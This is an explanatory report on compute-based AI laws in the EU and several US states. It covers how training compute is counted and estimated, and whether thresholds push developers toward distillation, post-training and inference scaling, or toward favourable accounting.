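# Whether compute-based AI rules shift research toward efficiency, distillation and post-training

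## What are compute-based AI rules, and how could they redirect research?

Compute-based AI rules are laws that apply to an AI model, or to its developer, only if training the model took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union sets this threshold at 10^25 operations, while California, New York and Illinois set it at 10^26, ten times as many. Developers whose models exceed the threshold have extra duties, such as assessing the model for catastrophic risks, publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents.

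Any such line gives developers some reason to stay below it. Since 2024, critics have warned that AI companies may do this by turning to methods that the count misses or understates: more efficient training, small models that learn from larger ones, extra training after the main run, and more computation each time someone uses the model. If the critics are right, these laws affect what AI researchers work on as well as how carefully they work.

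### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

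Two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of a model's training compute. One is its count of parameters, the adjustable numerical values that make up the model. The other is the number of tokens it reads in training, a token being a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. The rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

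Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. About 6,300 A100s could do this in ten weeks at their rated speed, but a real run would need more because chips rarely reach that speed. If the developer stopped at 8 trillion tokens, training would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold.

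### How developers build and use a model

The formula describes pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Researchers track its progress by the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Scaling laws are patterns, found by experiment, in how the loss falls as developers add parameters, data and compute.

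Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model toward those that scored well. A great deal of RL on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wrote that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. They also cited estimates that post-training improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The 1% figure dates from before the large RL runs behind today's reasoning models, but the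 possibility of a large gain in ability from a small addition to the compute count explains much of the later argument.

In distillation, a developer uses a strong existing model, the teacher, to generate answers, often with the reasoning behind them, and trains a smaller student model on that text. The student can gain skills that would have taken far more compute to learn from ordinary text. Each law's counting rules determine whether the compute used to train the teacher is included in the student's total.

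Running a finished model is called inference. Inference scaling means using more computation on each task, for instance by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts and keeping the best. This computation happens after training, so a threshold on training compute does not count it.

Algorithmic efficiency applies to all of these stages. It improves when researchers find better data, model designs and training methods, so that a given level of capability requires less training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months.

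### The thresholds and their status

Governments have put five main thresholds into effect or onto the statute book:

- President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a line at 10^26 operations. By Heim and Koessler's account, companies above it had to notify the US government of their plans, report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025.
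- The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give 2 August 2025 as the date from which the duties apply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, including fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).
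- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, has a line at 10^26 and two tiers of duty, which AGORA's copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets out in full. Every developer of a model above the line must publish a basic transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
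- New York's RAISE Act uses the same line and the same revenue test. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its duties resemble California's, but the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
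- Illinois became the third state when Governor Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The act copies the line and the revenue test and takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028 large developers must publish frameworks and pay for a yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

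Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51*, passing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The American state laws instead define a "frontier model" by the compute that went into it, so a general-purpose model below 10^26 FLOP falls outside the definition however capable it is. A developer with a reason to stay below a threshold therefore gains more certainty from doing so in California than in Europe.

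The thresholds also cover different numbers of models. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had found 33 models, from 12 developers, with disclosed training compute at or above the EU threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) repeats that count and adds that far fewer models exceed 10^26.

The state laws may not last in their present form. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the White House was also urging Congress to override them, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A developer planning a training run years ahead cannot be sure that a given compute threshold will still apply.

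### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that training compute was the most suitable available measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, mainly because it correlates with capability. More compute lowers a model's loss, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models can be misused in more ways and relied on more widely. They also gave practical reasons for using compute. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets, and because it tracks cost, a high threshold exempts small companies and universities.

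Regulators cannot apply the alternatives as early, because nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. Heim and Koessler accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk and recommended it only as an initial filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs.

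They also thought the measure fairly hard to evade. For a given model design and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, which is usually less dangerous. They regarded efficiency gains as the field's gradual progress rather than as circumvention. This argument holds when methods are fixed, but a developer who wants to stay below a compute threshold can change them.

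### The prediction that developers would game the line

Cohere, a company that builds language models, made that objection in July 2024. Its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), drew on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research lab, Cohere For AI. Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. The primer's list of possible consequences includes an incentive for developers to "game compute thresholds rather than meaningfully address risks". Cohere had a commercial interest in how governments regulate companies like itself.

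The argument depends on how many ways there are to make a model more capable without adding to its counted compute. Cohere pointed to cleaner training data, fine-tuning, distillation, step-by-step reasoning and the use of outside tools, as well as new model designs such as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. As evidence, it cited small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beats Falcon 180B with 180 billion.

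That comparison uses parameters, but the laws count operations. Meta trained the smaller model, Llama, on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The rule of thumb gives roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama still did better with about a fifth of the compute, which supports Cohere's point, but the gap in compute is much narrower than the 22-fold difference in size.

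Critics made a similar argument about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They said its fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could catch routine development while missing smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The EU's act and SB 53, California's later law, both provide for updates. The EU's act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary, including to reflect algorithmic improvements. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

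The incentive to stay under a compute threshold depends on how far above it a developer's planned model is. If better algorithms halve the compute a model needs every nine months, the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model in the example above could be trained under the EU's threshold after two or three months. A developer that close could trim its plans and lose very little. A 10^26 FLOP model would take about two and a half years to get under the same threshold, and competitors would be building larger models in the meantime. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about fourfold a year. For a company at the front of the field, staying under a threshold ten times lower makes sense only if the duties would be a greater burden than falling behind.

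### Three possible outcomes

People use "gaming" to describe outcomes with very different consequences. The first is a change of direction, in which developers research or build something different because of the rule. For example, a company might move staff and chips from ever larger pre-training runs to work on data quality, and its models a few years later would differ from the ones it would otherwise have made.

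A change of accounting means that developers build much the same thing, but less of its compute counts under the rules. For example, a company might distil a large model into a small one and, if the law allows, report only the compute used to train the small one. Reported compute would fall, even though total compute and the model's abilities could be close to what they would have been without the rule.

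The rule may also have no effect. Small models are cheaper to run, and customers pay for reasoning models because they solve harder problems. A company could adopt every method on Cohere's list for those reasons alone and end up below a threshold without considering it.

A distilled reasoning model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is consistent with all three. Telling them apart requires knowing what the developer would have done without the rule, which nobody can observe directly. The evidence is therefore mostly indirect: whether the shift began before the rule was expected, whether developers not subject to the rule made the same shift, and whether models cluster just below the compute threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

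## What do the rules count as training compute?

The methods that can keep a developer under a compute threshold depend on what the law counts toward the total. If it counts reinforcement learning (RL), moving compute from pre-training to RL leaves the total unchanged, so the developer gains only if RL yields more capability per operation. Developers can use any amount of a method the law leaves out without getting closer to the threshold.

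### Later training by the same developer

California's definition is the most explicit. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. If a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^25 on RL, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold even though pre-training alone does not. The law firm Cooley has warned developers that post-training could push a model across the threshold in this way.

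New York and Illinois copied California's sentence almost word for word. It appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act before that act took effect, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*. All three states count integer as well as floating-point operations, while the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point operations. The difference would matter only if someone trained a large model mainly in integer arithmetic.

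The EU's wording is broader and vaguer. Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, extends this to "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment. Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation (using a model to write training material) and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is not among the examples, but developers use it to enhance capabilities, so a company would struggle to argue that it doesn't count.

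The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also use a cumulative total. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects how compute is counted. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the level of the threshold, but that by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

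Earlier American rules were much looser about post-training. President Biden's executive order did not mention fine-tuning. It required the Commerce Department to set more detailed technical conditions. The department had not done so when Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined the order in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a survey of four ways around the thresholds.

The vetoed SB 1047, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered fine-tuning only in part. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and to models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos read this to mean that fine-tuning would not have counted if the starting model was below 10^26. On that reading, the model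 with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10^25 of RL would not have been covered by SB 1047, though it falls under SB 53. The 2024 warnings that developers would shift compute into post-training were therefore reasonable criticism of the American rules then under consideration, but they apply much less well to the state laws that followed.

A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have gone further than any of these laws by also covering models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Under this test, which the final bill left out, a developer who matched that performance with a tenth of the compute would still have had to comply.

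RL often relies on a reward model, a separate model trained to score the main model's attempts. It is less clear whether the rules count the compute used to train and run this model, which none of the laws mentions. California's phrase "computing for" RL plausibly covers running a reward model during training, and perhaps training it too. The EU's "activities and methods" could cover both.

The state laws count the original training run and later changes to the model, but appear to leave out earlier experiments, such as trial runs and failed designs. The first version of New York's RAISE Act explicitly limited its cost test to the final training run. A company can therefore spend heavily on finding a training method that needs half as much compute and then count only the run that uses it.

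### Synthetic data and the teacher's compute

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to generate the student's training text with the teacher, and to train the student on that text. Every law counts the compute used to train the student. The EU also counts the compute used to generate the text, because the text is synthetic data. The state laws do not mention synthetic data, and generating text before the student's training run begins is arguably not part of that run. Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the AI Act nor the executive order addressed the compute used to train the teacher.

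A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves out. Training a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Using it to generate 1 trillion tokens of training text takes another 2 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on that text and 9 trillion ordinary tokens takes 3 × 10^24. The EU would count both the generation and the student's training, for a total of 5 × 10^24, or half its threshold. California might count only the student's training, which is 3% of its threshold. If the teacher's training were included, the total would be about 1.25 × 10^26, above every threshold. The example doesn't show how much of the teacher's ability the student would acquire.

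New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models. The version it first passed of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or one distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million in compute. The distillation clause covered the student because of where its abilities came from, however small its own compute total, and did not add the teacher's compute to the student's.

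The clause applied only to supervised learning, and only where the student was smaller than the teacher and had similar or equivalent capabilities. The act also imposed duties only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have had none. The clause would mainly have affected large companies selling smaller versions of their own biggest models.

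The 2026 amendment repealed the whole article, including the distillation clause, and replaced it with one that uses California's definition and doesn't mention distillation. Cooley lists the distillation clause and the dollar-cost test among the provisions removed. No state law now covers a student model because of the teacher model it was distilled from. In the EU, the Commission would have to designate the student for its capabilities.

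Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could exploit this by training a teacher above the threshold, never putting it on the market, and selling only a distilled student that falls below the threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained, whether or not it releases the result, so the unreleased teacher would still be a frontier model. If the company is a large developer, its safety framework must address the risks of using the teacher internally, and it must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the student, and it can choose whether to report safety incidents involving the student. In the EU, the teacher's status is less certain, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the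 market.

### Building on another company's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company becomes a provider, with its own duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The working test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the company cannot know or estimate the original amount, fallback figures apply. Under this test, a company can add up to 10^25 FLOP of training to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, and 10^25 FLOP is also the systemic-risk threshold for a whole model. Few modifications today are expected to exceed one third, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes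 guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California has no one-third test, and its definitions leave a gap. SB 53 counts all the compute used to train a model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one company releases an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and an unrelated company adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP of RL. The total is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the result seems to be a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26. On a literal reading, nobody has any duties. Under the EU's test, the second company would be a provider because its RL used 44% as much compute as the original training.

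No court has settled whether the laws apply to companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models, and Cooley advises those companies to check. Partners could not easily exploit this uncertainty in New York, where the definition of a "person" includes a group of persons acting in concert. The case is harder when someone with no connection to an open-weight model's maker later modifies the model.

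### Computation after release

None of the rules counts inference as training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the AI Act, the revoked executive order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier AI and found that none of them attaches obligations to inference. The state laws count only the compute used to train or modify a model, and running a model does not modify it.

The same operations can still count if they happen during training. In RL, the model has to produce the attempts that training then rewards or discourages, and California's "computing for" RL most naturally includes producing them. A developer therefore adds to the total by having a model write a thousand solutions to a problem and training it on the best one, but not by having the finished model write a thousand solutions for a customer and handing over the best one.

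The laws compare as follows. "Unclear" means that the wording could support either reading.

| Law | Pre-training | RL by the same developer | Synthetic data | Teacher's training compute | Reward models | Inference after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Counts | Counts, under general wording | Counts | Not addressed in the Act | Unclear | Does not count |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (as amended), Illinois SB 315 | Counts | Counts, by name | Unclear | Does not appear to count | Unclear | Does not count |
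| RAISE Act as first passed (replaced) | Counts | Unclear | Unclear | Not added, but could bring the student under the act | Unclear | Does not count |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Counts | Separate test, only for models already covered | Unclear | Not addressed | Unclear | Does not count |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Counts | Unclear | Unclear | Not addressed | Unclear | Does not count |

A developer near a threshold can therefore lower its counted total through distillation or inference scaling, even if it uses as much compute as before or more, but not by moving the same compute into RL.

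### Proposals for closing the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds and suggested a legal fix for each of the four gaps they identified. They proposed that American rules count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derived this figure from a scaling law. A model's loss varies by about 1% through chance, so they treated a 2% fall as a clear improvement. Under the scaling law, a 2% fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%.

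The proposal included a minimum because small amounts of fine-tuning are common, and much of it serves to align models with human preferences. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone. SB 53 has no minimum, so a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and a tenth as much fine-tuning exceeds California's threshold, but it would have stayed below the threshold under the proposal. The 15% minimum also assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as much as further pre-training with the same compute would. However, a method mentioned in the proposal's footnotes sharply improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

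The second gap, which they call model reuse, includes distillation and two related ways of training a new model with help from existing ones. One fix would apply the duties to every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, released or not, much as New York's abandoned clause did. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for models trained this way, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. That more than covers the saving in one comparison they chart, where the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5.

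Model expansion, the third gap, means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. In the studies they collected, this saved 20% to 76% of the compute. They proposed lowering the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 for a wider margin. They think both stages of training probably count towards the EU's cumulative total, and California's "other material modifications" seems to cover the later stage too.

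For expansion, the lower threshold would thus mostly correct for compute that nobody spent. If a developer spends compute and leaves it out of the count, a law can fix that by counting it. Adjusting for savings has no obvious stopping point, because cleaner data and better model designs also save compute. Lowering the threshold for expanded models but not for models trained on cleaner data would just steer developers from one kind of efficiency to another.

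Inference compute is the hardest gap in the rules to fix. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can substitute for about a 100-fold increase in training compute, and more in mathematics and programming. They proposed converting the extra inference compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times the usual compute per request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. They accepted that the conversion rate varies by task and that regulators would have to monitor hundreds of small models. They also doubted that many developers would use this method, because it makes every answer more expensive.

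Lawmakers have not adopted these adjustments, but California could take them up in its first yearly review of SB 53's definitions, for which the Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. A rule based on the teacher model's compute could meet both conditions fairly well when the same company owns the teacher. A conversion for inference would meet them less well, because much of that compute depends on what users later ask the model to do.

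There is currently no federal compute threshold to adjust. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a newer executive order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute qualifies a model as frontier.

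## How precisely can training compute be estimated?

Developers calculate training compute from either the chips they used or the model they trained, rather than measuring it directly. They can therefore be unsure of the total even when a law lists every operation that counts. The choice of method can determine whether the law applies when the total is close to a threshold, but it hardly matters when the total is far from one.

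### Counting from the chips or from the model

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It stays well below 100% because chips are sometimes idle while data arrives from memory or earlier calculations finish. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) put it at 20% to 60% for language models.

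Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is close to the rating of an Nvidia H100. At full speed, the chips would perform 2.59 × 10^25 FLOP. They would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 38.6% utilisation, so 40% would put the run just over it, at 1.04 × 10^25, and 35% just under it, at 9.1 × 10^24. Before the run starts, the company can only forecast utilisation, and an error of a few percentage points could make it misjudge whether the model will cross the threshold.

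The model method estimates training compute with a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens, so it doesn't have to forecast utilisation. The formula omits some operations, mainly part of the work of relating each token to the others in a text, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed one, a gap of about 6%. Only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts. A model trained mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed formula.

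The two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough published detail to apply both. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators average them. They propose the geometric mean in the main text but the harmonic mean in the annex. If the two estimates were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.006 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 9.9 × 10^24, below it.

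The two methods are also not always independent. Developers often calculate utilisation from the number of tokens their chips process each second, using the model's size to convert tokens into operations. Putting that utilisation figure into the hardware formula gives the same answer as the model method.

### Choices that change the total

Switching from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit numbers typically doubles a chip's peak speed. The European Commission's guidelines count every operation equally whatever its precision, so a developer can't discount 8-bit operations. The hardware method still depends on using the right peak speed, though. If a company trains in 8-bit numbers and measures utilisation against the 8-bit peak, but enters the 16-bit peak in the formula, it underestimates its total by half.

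Erben and colleagues suggest that for BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions, the six in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, which would open a much wider gap. But they derived that figure from energy savings, and an addition still counts as an operation however little energy it uses. The figure also conflicts with their own advice to count all operations equally.

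The EU guidelines let developers leave recomputation out of their compute totals. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory, then recompute them later. Repeating the whole forward pass through the model would raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a developer whose chip logs include recomputation can deduct up to a quarter of the logged total. Deducting the full quarter would reduce the 30-day example from 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP to 7.8 × 10^24. California's definition doesn't mention recomputation.

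Estimates of training compute can be wrong by a large factor for sparse models. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. If it has 1 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would give 9 × 10^25, twenty times too much. Specialists agree that only the active parameters count, which leaves little room for discretion. The error mostly affects outsiders who don't know how many parameters are active.

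The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning (RL), known as rollouts, are easy to undercount. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. The possible undercount is smaller for language models, but it can still matter near a regulatory threshold. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, put the RL compute of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at a fifth of its pre-training compute. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and the same proportion of RL would total 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer left out half of the RL compute, the reported total would be 9.9 × 10^24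 FLOP, just below the threshold.

Developers often generate more training material than they keep. In an example from the European Commission, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100. If the generating model and the model being trained are the same size, each sample takes two units of compute to generate and six to train on. The correct total is then 260 units, but a company that counted only the 10 samples it kept would report 80.

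The guidelines make an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer can therefore exclude the compute used to generate a dataset from its total by publishing the dataset. This would give competitors the data, but a company just over the threshold might accept that.

When a developer trains on data generated by another company's model, it may not be able to calculate how much compute went into generating that data. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, though it notes that phi-4 is known for its unusually large share of synthetic data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, and customers who use a model over the internet can't see its parameters or the chips it runs on,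 so they have to guess the compute and can justify a wide range of figures.

The largest exclusion covers failed and exploratory runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, so some of it would count in the EU. The estimate relies on press reports of OpenAI's finances, and Epoch AI calls related figures from similar reporting "quite uncertain". The excluded compute could still be several times the counted compute. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", which leaves open how to treat experiments that an AI agent designs and learns from.

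They also let developers leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher or a reward model, two cases that the AI Act leaves open. The exclusion does not mention the compute used to run a reward model during training. In some methods, running the extra models takes almost no compute. One stage of training for Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues calculate that this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the passes through a reference copy of the model, or roughly 0.001% of the total.

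The rules for reused components can matter far more. Erben and colleagues considered ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP and then combined into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommended counting only the largest, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines count the compute behind all the combined parameters, which gives 10^26. The stricter rule prevents developers from hiding compute by assembling a large model out of smaller ones, although Erben and colleagues saw no evidence that this would become common. But merging models doesn't improve them in proportion to the compute behind them, so counting all of it gives developers a reason to abandon a technique that some already use.

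### How accurate a reported figure must be

In the EU, a provider may use any estimation method as long as the result is, in its own best judgement, accurate to within 30%. A reported 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP is consistent with a true figure between about 6.4 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25. Any honest report between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could therefore describe a model that exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The guidelines' annex on estimation has no provision letting a provider subtract the margin from its best estimate, and no instructions for cases where the range of possible values includes the threshold.

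The European Commission expects providers to document their estimation method, assumptions and uncertainty. The AI Act separately requires them to keep records of compute used, training time and energy consumed, and to provide these records on request. Erben and colleagues would add the chips used in each phase, the measured utilisation and the number of active parameters. They advise against requiring logs for every chip, because hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips and the records would be unmanageable.

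In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, recommends allowing approximations only if together they change the total by less than 5%. It prefers the model method where precision matters and accepts the hardware method as a first check. Like the Commission, it counts all number formats equally and leaves out recomputation and discarded versions. It also proposes that a developer with several variants of one model above a threshold report only the best one every six months. California's definition of a frontier model doesn't specify a method or a margin of error.

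Heim and Koessler recommended following the Forum's guidance in 2024, but thought the exact details "not critical" because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals about ten weeks of growth. Their argument works for a company whose models are getting steadily larger, since it will soon cross the threshold whatever method it uses, but not for one that wants to stop just below it. That company would choose its model's size and its accounting method together, and a 30% margin and a few favourable assumptions could allow a noticeably larger model.

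### Estimating models that nobody has disclosed

Many developers publish neither their compute nor the figures needed to work it out, so most public knowledge of who exceeds the thresholds comes from outside estimates, above all Epoch AI's. In *Estimation*, an account of its methods, Epoch says it prefers to count operations from the model's design where the details are public. Otherwise, it uses the hardware method and fills the gaps with assumptions, such as a utilisation of 30% to 50%. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, it took a published figure of 2,500 chip-days, assumed 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, and arrived at 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the missing details of number format and chip settings could change the estimate fourfold.

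When even the hardware is undisclosed, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each of many benchmarks, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known, and then estimates how much compute would usually produce the undisclosed model's score. This method overestimates compute for models trained more efficiently than usual, for example through distillation. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

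Epoch assigns each estimate one of three confidence levels, each with a 90% interval. The table shows these intervals for a model estimated at exactly the EU's threshold.

| Epoch's label | Error | Plausible range for an estimate of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

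GPT-4's estimate is in the last group because it relies on second-hand reports about training time and hardware. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data generation out of its totals, so its figures can be lower than the totals that count under EU law.

Errors of this size make it hard to detect developers bunching just below a threshold. If ten developers each stopped 5% below the EU's threshold, even Epoch's best estimates could range from a third of the threshold to almost three times it. The lack of a cluster in Epoch's data is therefore weak evidence that developers aren't trying to stay just below the threshold. A convincing test would need the developers' own compute figures.

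### Who can check a developer's figure

A developer can under-report training compute by mistake, by choosing the most favourable defensible assumptions, or by lying. Most recorded discrepancies, such as the 6% gap for Llama 3.1, come from differences in method. Erben and colleagues discuss deliberate under-reporting as a risk but cite no instance of it. That is only mildly reassuring, because few people could detect it. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures and that none had set up an independent technical check.

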